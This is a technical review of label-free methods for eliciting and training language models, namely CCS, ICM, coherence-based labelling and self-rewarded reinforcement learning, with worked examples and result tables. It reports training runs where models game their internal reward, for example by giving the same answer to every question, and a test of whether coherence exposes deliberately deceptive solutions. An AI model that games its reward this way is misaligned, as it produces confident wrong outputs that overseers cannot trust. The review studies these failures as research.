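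The loss does not determine which side is "true", because swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading matched the golden labels better. Many features other than truth also satisfy the loss, which is a more serious problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes–no property of the questions, both terms of the loss are zero on every question if $p^+$ is 1 and $p^-$ is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. Consistency between a statement and its negation therefore can't single out truth, and what CCS finds depends on which property stands out in the hidden states.

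### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM keeps a logical check and adds a second criterion, mutual predictability. A base model reads the other items with their labels as examples in its prompt, then reads item $x_i$, and a program records the probability it gives to the label $y_i$. The sum of the log-probabilities over the labelled set $D$ is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

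The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can pick up from the examples. The logical part, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts contradictions according to rules that the developer supplies, and the full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Wen and colleagues start with a weight $\alpha$ of 50. They illustrate the score with four statements about which of two acts is more harmless. Statement $x_1$ is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and $x_2$ is the reverse. Statement $x_3$ is that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and $x_4$ is the reverse.

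The rule is that $x_1$ and $x_2$ must have different labels, and so must $x_3$ and $x_4$. Wen and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose the model predicts each label from the other three with probability 0.9 under the intended labelling and 0.6 when every label is flipped. Suppose the probability is 0.95 when all four are labelled True, since a model that has just read three examples labelled True tends to continue the pattern.

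| Labels of $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Probability of each label | $\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)$ | $\mathcal{I}(D)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True (intended) | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False (mirror image) | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Flipping every label in the intended labelling produces one that marks lying and hacking tests as acceptable, yet is just as logically consistent. Only the model's predictions distinguish the two, so the result depends on what the model learned about harmlessness in pretraining.

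The all-True labelling contains two contradictory pairs and still gets the best score. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the penalty is 4, but the more predictable labels gain 10.8 points. The penalty would outweigh this gain only if $\alpha$ were below about 18.5. Wen and colleagues sometimes lower $\alpha$ to 20 or 30, which would not be enough here. The search therefore has to remove contradictions directly.

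### The search and the repair step

Two possible labels for each of 2,000 items give $2^{2000}$ labellings, far too many to score. ICM builds up one labelling step by step, in a way that resembles simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. The program gives random labels to eight items and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items with a logical link to labelled ones get about 100 times the usual chance of selection.
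3. It gives the item whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
4. It repairs any contradictions that this label causes.
5. It computes the change in score, $\Delta$. If the score rose, the new labels stay. Otherwise they stay with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls as the search goes on.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the dataset is labelled. To repair a contradiction, the program takes the two conflicting items, tries each combination of labels that the rules allow, and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" are already labelled True, and the program also labels a new item, "5 + 5 = 10", True. It can change either the new label or the label of "5 + 5 = 8" to False. Changing the old label fits better with "3 + 4 = 7", so that option scores higher. Because the repair comes before the scoring, a correct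 new label can be kept even when it contradicts an earlier mistake.

The prose description picks the best consistent combination, but the published pseudocode keeps a repair only if it raises the score. Under that condition, the all-True labelling in the example would never become the intended one. The two repairs would take the score from −14.3 to −21.1, so at least one of them would lower it and be rejected. An implementation that always accepts repairs avoids this problem.

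The weight also affects how fast the search accepts labels. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding a label lowers the score unless it makes other labels easier to predict. At a weight of 50, a label with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points. With the published settings and natural logarithms, the temperature is 10 at the first step and about 1.3 at the thousandth, so the chance of accepting a drop of that size falls from 59% to under 2%. This is why Wen and colleagues sometimes reduce the weight. They decide whether to do so from the speed of the search, without validation data.

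The number of random labels at the start matters too. The model labels almost at random if it starts with none, because it has no examples of the task, and the search often gets stuck if every item starts with a random label. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, since later steps can revise early labels.

### Results against golden and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four classification tasks. GSM8K has solutions that are either correct or incorrect, TruthfulQA has answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca has pairs of assistant responses to compare for helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth task is to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on each kind of label, using the 8B model for GSM8K and the 70B model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. CCS trains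 only a probe, and its figures use the best layer and whichever assignment of true and false gives higher accuracy.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Blog authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| CCS | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% | – |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |

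ICM came within about one point of golden labels in every such comparison Wen and colleagues made. On Alpaca it beat the human labels by 2.5 points, but each training item was labelled by only one annotator, while the test labels were majority votes of four. The Alpaca result therefore doesn't show that ICM would beat careful human supervision.

The TruthfulQA result needs a larger correction. Wen and colleagues describe its rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true, but in January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported that the consistency groups came from the golden labels. Two answers to a question had to share a label if their golden labels matched, and had to differ otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. If the model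 labels one of them False, the rule makes the other three False too. The 90.9% therefore depends partly on golden labels, so comparing it with CCS on this dataset is not fair. GSM8K and Alpaca do not have this problem, because GSM8K's rule compares final answers and Alpaca's compares the two orders of a pair.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models simply tolerate noisy labels. They made a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with random errors, and put each set into Llama's prompt as examples. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. This seems likely, because errors that follow the model's own concept, unlike random ones, don't make the examples contradict one another. If so, ICM's remaining errors are systematic, and training on more of its labels would not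 average them out.

Removing the logical rules lowered accuracy moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it made the search almost always end by giving every item the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method's performance comes mostly from mutual predictability and that the rules mainly prevent such failures.

ICM's dependence on the model's concepts also explains why it could not find the hidden preference for poems about the sun. Labels based on that preference might have been quite predictable once most labels followed it, but the search started from eight random labels and nothing steered it towards the preference.

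### Training an assistant on ICM's labels

ICM needs all the labelled examples to fit into one prompt, which is impossible when each conversation runs to thousands of tokens. For assistant training, Wen and colleagues replaced the examples in the prompt with fine-tuning:

1. The base model labels every item, and a program resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident label.
2. The program splits the data into parts, keeping logically linked items together.
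3. For each part, it fine-tunes a model on all the other parts and uses that model to relabel the part it has not seen.
4. It resolves contradictions again, merges the parts, trains the model on the new labels and repeats.

This version still favours labels that a model can predict from the rest of the data, although it never computes $U$, has no temperature and never rejects labels.

Wen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku for the assistant experiment in the June 2025 version of their paper and Claude 4 Sonnet for the one in the January 2026 revision. Both experiments start from base models and compare ICM with Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

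| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Reward model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Preference pairs | Nearly 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Reward model on RewardBench | 75.0%, against 72.2% with human labels | About 79%, below the model with human labels |
| Assistant against its human-supervised counterpart | Won 60% of comparisons | Equal on average |

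In the Haiku experiment, ICM labelled only 6,000 pairs. A reward model trained on those pairs labelled the rest, and a second reward model was trained on the full set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that using an older model for the rewards than for the assistant was an oversight. Both assistants were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. A 60% win rate between two lightly trained assistants is therefore weak evidence of how a finished product would perform.

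The Sonnet result is more modest but comes from a stronger model. The assistant trained with ICM's labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. A separate reward model, which Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants, so the scores measure agreement with Anthropic's production standard. The experiment didn't test which assistant people preferred.

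Human labels still help in training some reward models. With Sonnet, ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6%, but did worse on average than training on 5,000 human labels. Most of the reward models were close to chance on the difficult hard-chat and mathematics parts of the evaluation, while Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66% on them. With Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed training on the same number of human labels. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to outperform human labels again once models are broadly superhuman, but in these experiments the stronger model made better use of human labels.

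### Simpler methods recover most of the gain

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter, using the same datasets and similar settings. Their simplest baseline, a prompt containing a few examples with random labels, closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many golden labels. Examples show the model what the task is and how to answer, even when the labels are wrong. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label scored within one point of golden labels. On GSM8K, random labels reached about 61% and golden labels about 68%.

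Most of that remaining gap closed with bootstrapping, which works as follows:

1. The model labels some of the items without any examples.
2. Eight of these predictions, half True and half False, become examples for labelling other items.
3. The new predictions become examples for a longer prompt with 32 or 128 of them.

Between rounds, a program can also remove contradictions by keeping the highest-scoring answer to each question and marking every conflicting answer False. Bootstrapping with this rule closed 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting, and 91% to 99% when the labels were used for fine-tuning. Using only the most confident predictions as examples added little after the first round. The procedure closely resembles the variant that Wen and colleagues used for the Sonnet assistant.

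Bootstrapping also takes much less computation. Each time ICM checks a label, it recomputes the probability of every label already in the set, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items, with one check each, takes about 33,000 passes through the model. Wen and colleagues report an average of two to four checks per item. The June 2025 version calls these checks forward passes, which greatly understates the computation required. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 processors to label 256 items with Llama 3.1 70B, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

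They also could not reproduce ICM's results with the released code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 items. On the blog posts, it peaked near 65% and fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other researchers reported similar problems. However, one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings with separate code on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The baselines in the original paper may also have been too low. Its prompts ended in a space, which tends to make Llama predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved the results with random labels.

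More data favoured golden labels over most label-free methods. Wen and colleagues trained on 2,000 to 2,600 items per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full GSM8K and Alpaca sets, with about 30,000 items, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly ten points. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. Fixing the labels before training prevented the collapse but brought no gain from the extra data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size, where it would require a prohibitive amount of compute.

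The likely explanation is that a model mostly learns how to use what it already knows from a small training set, and also learns something new from a large one. Its own labels can only help it use what it already knows. Matching 2,000 golden labels is therefore a low standard, at least on these tasks. The tasks were also favourable, with balanced labels and clear answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapping often produces labels based on another feature when that feature is more salient than truth.

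### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why labels that fit together should tend to be correct. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability that the model gives to the whole set, one answer after another:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P_\theta\big(y_n \mid x_n,\,(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\big)$$

Information theory links probability to code length, so if a sender and a receiver share the same model, $-\chi$ is the number of bits needed to transmit all the answers, apart from rounding. Coherent answers take fewer bits because each one makes the next easier to predict. If the model predicts each of 2,560 labels with probability 0.9, transmitting them takes 389 bits, compared with 2,560 bits for random labels.

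Choosing answers jointly can give a different result from choosing the most likely answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a person uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.3. Four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, each have probability 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, even though mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 to 0.3) and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries.

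Maximising coherence does not necessarily maximise the share of correct answers, which benchmarks usually report. In this example, if the probabilities are accurate, answering "mayonnaise" twice gives the best chance of getting both answers right, but each answer is right only 30% of the time, compared with 35% for mustard and ketchup.

ICM's score is similar to coherence, except that the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The difference should be small when there are many weakly related items, because a few more examples hardly change a prediction, but it can matter when items are strongly related. Suppose two statements always have the same label, and the model gives "both True" a probability of 0.8 and "both False" 0.2. Either label predicts the other perfectly, so both labellings have a mutual predictability of zero, the maximum. Their coherence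 is −0.3 and −2.3 bits respectively, because coherence includes the probability of the first label, which the model predicts without seeing the other.

The definition assumes that the order of the answers doesn't matter. This is true of exact Bayesian reasoning but only approximately true of language models, whether they learn from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Nobody has bounded the resulting error. Qiu and colleagues note that the search methods remain well defined without the assumption, although the link to description length is then only approximate.

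### What the theory proves

The first theorem concerns a mixture of labelled and unlabelled items. If $N$ randomly chosen items have golden labels, then with probability $1-\delta$, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the items differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

A shorter description gives a tighter bound. But for the 389-bit labelling, with 1,000 golden labels and 95% confidence, the bound is 63 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. With no golden labels, the bound is infinite.

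According to the main theorem, among methods that prefer short descriptions, the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy comes from measuring the description with the model closest, in KL divergence, to the process that produced the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. The proof considers bad outcomes so unlikely that $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is much larger than the description length. If $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is ten times the description length in the 389-bit example, the lower bound stays below zero until there are thousands of labelled examples, more than the dataset contains. The theorem can be informative only if pretraining counts as a very large supply of labels.

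Qiu and colleagues caution that the method with the best lower bound is not necessarily the best in practice, and they have not compared coherence with other ways of preferring simple answers. For training without any labels, they conjecture that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to fitting labelled data with a preference for short descriptions, provided the number of unlabelled items is roughly proportional to the amount of relevant labelled data behind the model. Their supporting argument assumes, among other things, that total training loss is proportional to the number of errors.

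The search can still choose a false set of answers if that set is coherent. According to Qiu and colleagues, the true answers must have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the model. That condition seems necessary but not sufficient, because the search looks for the most coherent set, and a false set can score higher than the true one even when both are above average. The all-True labelling in the four-statement example outscores the true labelling in this way under ICM's score. The method needs the true answers to be more coherent than every alternative the search is likely to reach, and no one can check that without knowing the true answers.

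### Early tests of the theory

The experiments give the theory some support. In one, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and for incorrect but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. When it scored about five related solutions together, the honest ones raised one another's probabilities more than the deceptive ones did. Comparing answers across questions therefore showed a difference that judging each answer alone had missed. However, GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and deception that arises in training may look different.

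Another experiment improved answers by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws some answers given the others. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered sets of 100 GSM8K questions, with its own current answers as examples in the prompt. Averaged over 100 repetitions, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from about 30% to 40% on separate test questions. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires ground-truth labels. Sampling was unstable when the prompt always used the latest answers, so half of the draws used the original prompt.

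A third experiment, which Qiu and colleagues describe as lightly cherry-picked, used twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. After 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them in the emotional style. Its explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike in style, but a person who wanted to know how photosynthesis works would have preferred the original explanation.

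## Why the gains rise and then fall, and how to watch a training run

Training on an internal reward often improves a model for a while and then makes it worse. He et al. observed this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems. At first, accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a run trained with true answers. In the later stage, which researchers call collapse, accuracy fell while the internal reward kept rising. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agree with an answer key, also fell. He et al. attribute both stages to sharpening, which helps where the model's most likely answers are right and hurts where they are wrong.

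### How the most common answer takes over

Consider one question, and let $p$ be the probability that a sample ends in the majority answer. If the current policy serves as the reference model, the best policy for the drift-penalised objective reweights each solution by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solutions that match the majority earn a reward of 1, so their weight is $e^{1/\beta}$, and all others have a weight of 1. Dividing by the total gives the new probability:

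$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)} \qquad\text{or, as odds,}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, each update multiplies the majority answer's odds by 2.72, so a majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 moves to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. This happens whether or not the answer is right. If the right answer is a runner-up that starts at 0.30, the same three updates reduce it to 0.03.

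Developers use much smaller values of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, one full update would raise 0.40 to more than 0.999. Real runs are slower because each training step moves the policy only part of the way to the optimum.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Repeated updates bring $p$ to 1, as He and colleagues prove. The final policy gives only the answer that won the first vote, and the solutions leading to that answer keep their original proportions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues stated a similar result earlier in their CoVo paper.

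The proof treats a training step as a fraction $\eta$ of the full update. In the long run, each step multiplies the remaining gap, $1-p$, by about

$$1 - \eta\,\big(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\big)$$

The theorem's rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ holds only if $\eta$ is 1, meaning that training reaches the optimum before each new vote. With $\beta$ at 1, each full update eventually cuts the gap to 37% of its previous size. A step with $\eta$ at 0.1 cuts it to only 94%, so the same progress takes about 15 times as many steps. $\eta$ must also stay above some fixed minimum. Otherwise, $p$ could rise at every step and still level off at, say, 0.7.

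The derivation resets the reference model to the current policy at every step, whereas an ordinary drift penalty keeps the original model as the reference. With $\beta$ at 1, a fixed reference would stop the majority answer's probability from rising above 0.64. The penalties developers use are too weak to do this. With a coefficient of 0.005, moving all the probability to an answer that began at 0.40 incurs a penalty of $0.005 \times \log(1/0.40)$, or about 0.005, and raises the reward by 0.60. In He and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of this size delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

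The theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes. This held when He and colleagues trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answers rose from 7–15% of the samples to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

The assumption that majority answers stay fixed is doubtful when a model trains on many questions, because every update changes weights that all the questions share. If majorities never changed, training could not make single answers more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote. But on a set of competition problems, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-answer accuracy to 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for the untrained model's vote over 1,024 samples, so training must have turned some wrong majorities into right ones.

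### How soon runs collapse

He and colleagues varied four settings to see whether poor tuning caused the collapse. The table shows the effects on majority-vote runs.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 made the votes' accuracy unstable. 1.2 stayed stable longest but had a lower peak than 1.0. |
| Questions per update, from a batch of 64 | With 1, the run collapsed within 20 steps. With all 64, it was most stable. |
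| Samples per question | With 32, the run collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the data. |
| Drift penalty of 0.005 | It gave small early gains, less steady training and a short delay. |

Splitting a batch into many small updates harms training because the later updates use samples and rewards from a policy that has already changed. Voting over more samples leads to earlier collapse, which is more surprising because a larger vote is more reliable. He et al. attribute the earlier collapse to a stronger signal in favour of the majority. When they combined the most stable settings, the run still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

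The timing depends heavily on the model. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on another model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. A larger model did not always last longer, as Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). On DAPO, performance under majority-vote training peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached. On the easier MATH problems, performance matched the peak from training with true answers and collapsed only after more than two passes through the data.

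Certainty rewards can fail much sooner. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several base models on MATH with three such rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually below its starting level, although Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. They also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH500 by correctness and format:

| Training step | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
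|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The early gain of 28 answers came entirely from better formatting. The model solved no more problems at step 20 than at the start, and 30 fewer at step 40. (The paper puts the last total at 235, apparently because two columns are swapped, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

*No Free Lunch* attributes the decline to overconfidence. As certainty rewards reduce entropy, the model uses words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a change of approach, less often. In Qwen3-1.7B's responses, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. The paper also tested models made by mixing the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Those with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or below gained little or nothing. He et al.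 object that base models start with higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapse sooner. Both findings could be true if entropy indicates how much a model can gain early on, but not how long the gain will last.

### The collapse step as a test of a model

He et al. measure the differences between models with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's accuracy with one attempt and with 256. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs.

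The paper says the measure needs no true answers, but reward accuracy compares each reward with an answer key. A developer without labels would need a substitute, such as the step at which the internal reward jumps. Reward accuracy also falls below the 1% threshold far too late to serve as a signal to stop. If all samples agree, reward accuracy equals the share of questions on which the shared answer is right, so a value below 1% means the model already gets almost everything wrong.

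### What the outputs look like

He and colleagues compared five rewards and found three patterns of failure:

- **Slow decay.** Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy gradually and lasted through one pass.
- **Very short answers.** Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made the model confident and brief.
- **Repetition.** Rewarding low token entropy or a high average log-probability led the model to pad its answers with repeated, predictable text.

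Self-certainty may belong in the first group only in this set-up. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports runs with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero.

Training with majority voting can also collapse abruptly, so that the model gives the same answer to every question. It then gets the maximum reward without solving anything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision? (2026)* gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose in one, and derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed in the other. Both times it gave 0 as the final answer, as did all the other samples. In the runs of Shafayat and colleagues, even the reasoning disappeared, and the model wrote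 nearly random tokens before its standard answer.

### Why small training sets are safer

To see how training affects answers to individual questions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

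They then varied the number of DAPO problems in majority-vote training from 32 to 16,384, with training fixed at 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The contrast between 32 and 512 held for all three random seeds. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024.

He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32. Shafayat et al. offer a more specific explanation for a similar result on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once all samples for a question agree, their advantages are zero and the question no longer changes the model. With batches of 32, a set of 32 problems repeats 600 times in 600 steps, so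 the samples for each problem soon agree. A set of 512 repeats only about 38 times, so questions whose samples still disagree keep pushing the model towards any habit that produces agreement.

A small training set can be useful even when its labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes in training were right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. In a similar test, they trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. Two other problems changed from wrong to right, but these were the same two that had done so when the model trained on them directly, so they were not a random choice.

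### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Analyzing a single question cannot explain these gains. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, look at the whole batch instead. They estimate that less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question, and the rest comes from the other questions in the batch. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

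Wrong votes do little harm in a large batch if they push the weights in unrelated directions. If $B$ updates each have length 1 and an average alignment of $\bar\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical directions, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{B\,\big(1 + (B-1)\,\bar\rho\big)}$$

On questions where the majority vote was correct, Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 among the updates from true answers, which means 256 of these updates add up to a length of 41. The errors from wrong votes had almost no alignment, so 256 of them would add up to only about 16. On all five models tested, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error.

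Reward errors that follow a common pattern do not cancel out. Flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share on the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses destroyed that direction. Rewards that favour one kind of response on every question, such as confident ones, also produced updates that matched the true update less well.

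These results explain the early gains better than the later stage. The reported alignment figures come from the first 20 steps, and the run trained on true answers still ended with more accurate votes on new questions. The comparison also leaves out questions on which all samples were right or all were wrong, because true answers produce no update for them. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in one batch. Majority voting can only reinforce mistakes on questions the model never gets right, so the comparison omits some of its worst cases.

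The same reasoning suggests why collapse can be sudden. A habit such as answering 0 to everything raises agreement on every question at once, so every update that favours it points in the same direction.

### The self-confirming loop

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues study the errors in the rewards themselves. When the majority is right, greater confidence makes the rewards more accurate. When it is wrong, greater confidence makes them less accurate, and the next update strengthens the mistake. They propose three measures, in which $r_i$ is the reward used for sample $i$, $r_i^*$ is the reward from an answer key, and $\tilde r_i$ is the reward the policy would have given from its own samples alone:

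$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*| \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i| \qquad \rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}} - \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The first is the size of the error, which for 0-or-1 rewards is one minus reward accuracy. The second shows how closely the reward follows the policy's own preferences. In the third, FN is the total reward withheld from right answers, FP is the total reward given to wrong ones, and $a$ is the share of samples that are right. If right and wrong samples had the same error rate, FN/FP would equal $a/(1-a)$. A negative value of the third quantity therefore means too much reward for wrong answers.

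In the earlier example, eight samples end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 7, and the right answer is 15. The vote rewards the four samples that end in 12 and withholds reward from the two that end in 15, so six of the eight rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.75. The self-bias is 1, as it always is when a policy's own vote sets the reward. If a second model supplied the label 15 instead, six of the eight rewards would differ from those set by the policy's vote, and the self-bias would be 0.25.

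The skew for this question is $2/4 - 2/6$, or +0.17, which suggests too little reward for right answers. With majority voting, a question with a wrong majority always has a skew of zero or more, because the winning answer is one of the wrong answers and cannot have more samples than all of them together. The skew becomes informative over a batch. Adding a second question with eight right samples changes it to $2/4 - 10/6$, or −1.17.

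Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with majority voting and using the true answers to correct some of the rewards. Without corrections, final accuracy was 57.6%. Restoring every wrongly withheld reward raised it to 74.8%. Removing only 30% of the rewards for wrong answers raised it slightly more, to 75.4%, and removing all of them raised it to 96.0%. In separate experiments with the same total error, rewarding wrong answers still did more harm than withholding rewards from correct ones.

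Their remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), trains two copies of the model on different parts of the data. Both copies answer every question, and their combined samples determine the reward. The reward is close to an ordinary 0-or-1 vote when the copies agree with confidence, and moves towards each answer's share of the samples when they don't. The method also limits how many samples of each answer enter the update, and merges the two copies into one model at the end. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on DAPO, averaged over six competition benchmarks.

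| Training reward | Accuracy of single answers | At least one of eight answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER performs nearly as well as training with true answers. Most of the internal rewards made single answers more accurate, but all of them reduced the number of problems the model could solve in eight attempts (last column). Sharpening would have this effect, since it removes rare correct answers along with rare mistakes.

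The effect is much larger on the arithmetic problems, which Tan and colleagues generated so that the model could not have seen them. Majority voting raised single-answer accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4%, but the share of problems solved in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. RLER with four copies reached 71.5% and 75.8% on the same two measures, well below the 93.2% and 95.5% reached by training with true answers. The benefit of combining the copies also shrinks late in training. On DAPO, their combined vote's lead over a single copy's vote peaked at 4.9 points partway through and ended at 2.1, although the copies still differed from each other much more than at the start.

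### Methods that keep their gains for longer

Two simple changes helped prevent collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. In one, they labeled every question in advance by a vote among the untrained model's answers and kept those labels fixed throughout training. The run stayed stable and performed about as well as one with fresh votes. In the other, they trained only on the third of DAPO where the model's initial answers agreed most, which can be selected without true answers. Training ran for three passes without collapse and performed comparably to training on all of DAPO with true answers.

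Fixed labels do not prevent accuracy from collapsing if the samples are fixed too. He et al. generated one set of samples for 1,024 questions and trained on it for 1,024 updates. The internal reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero.

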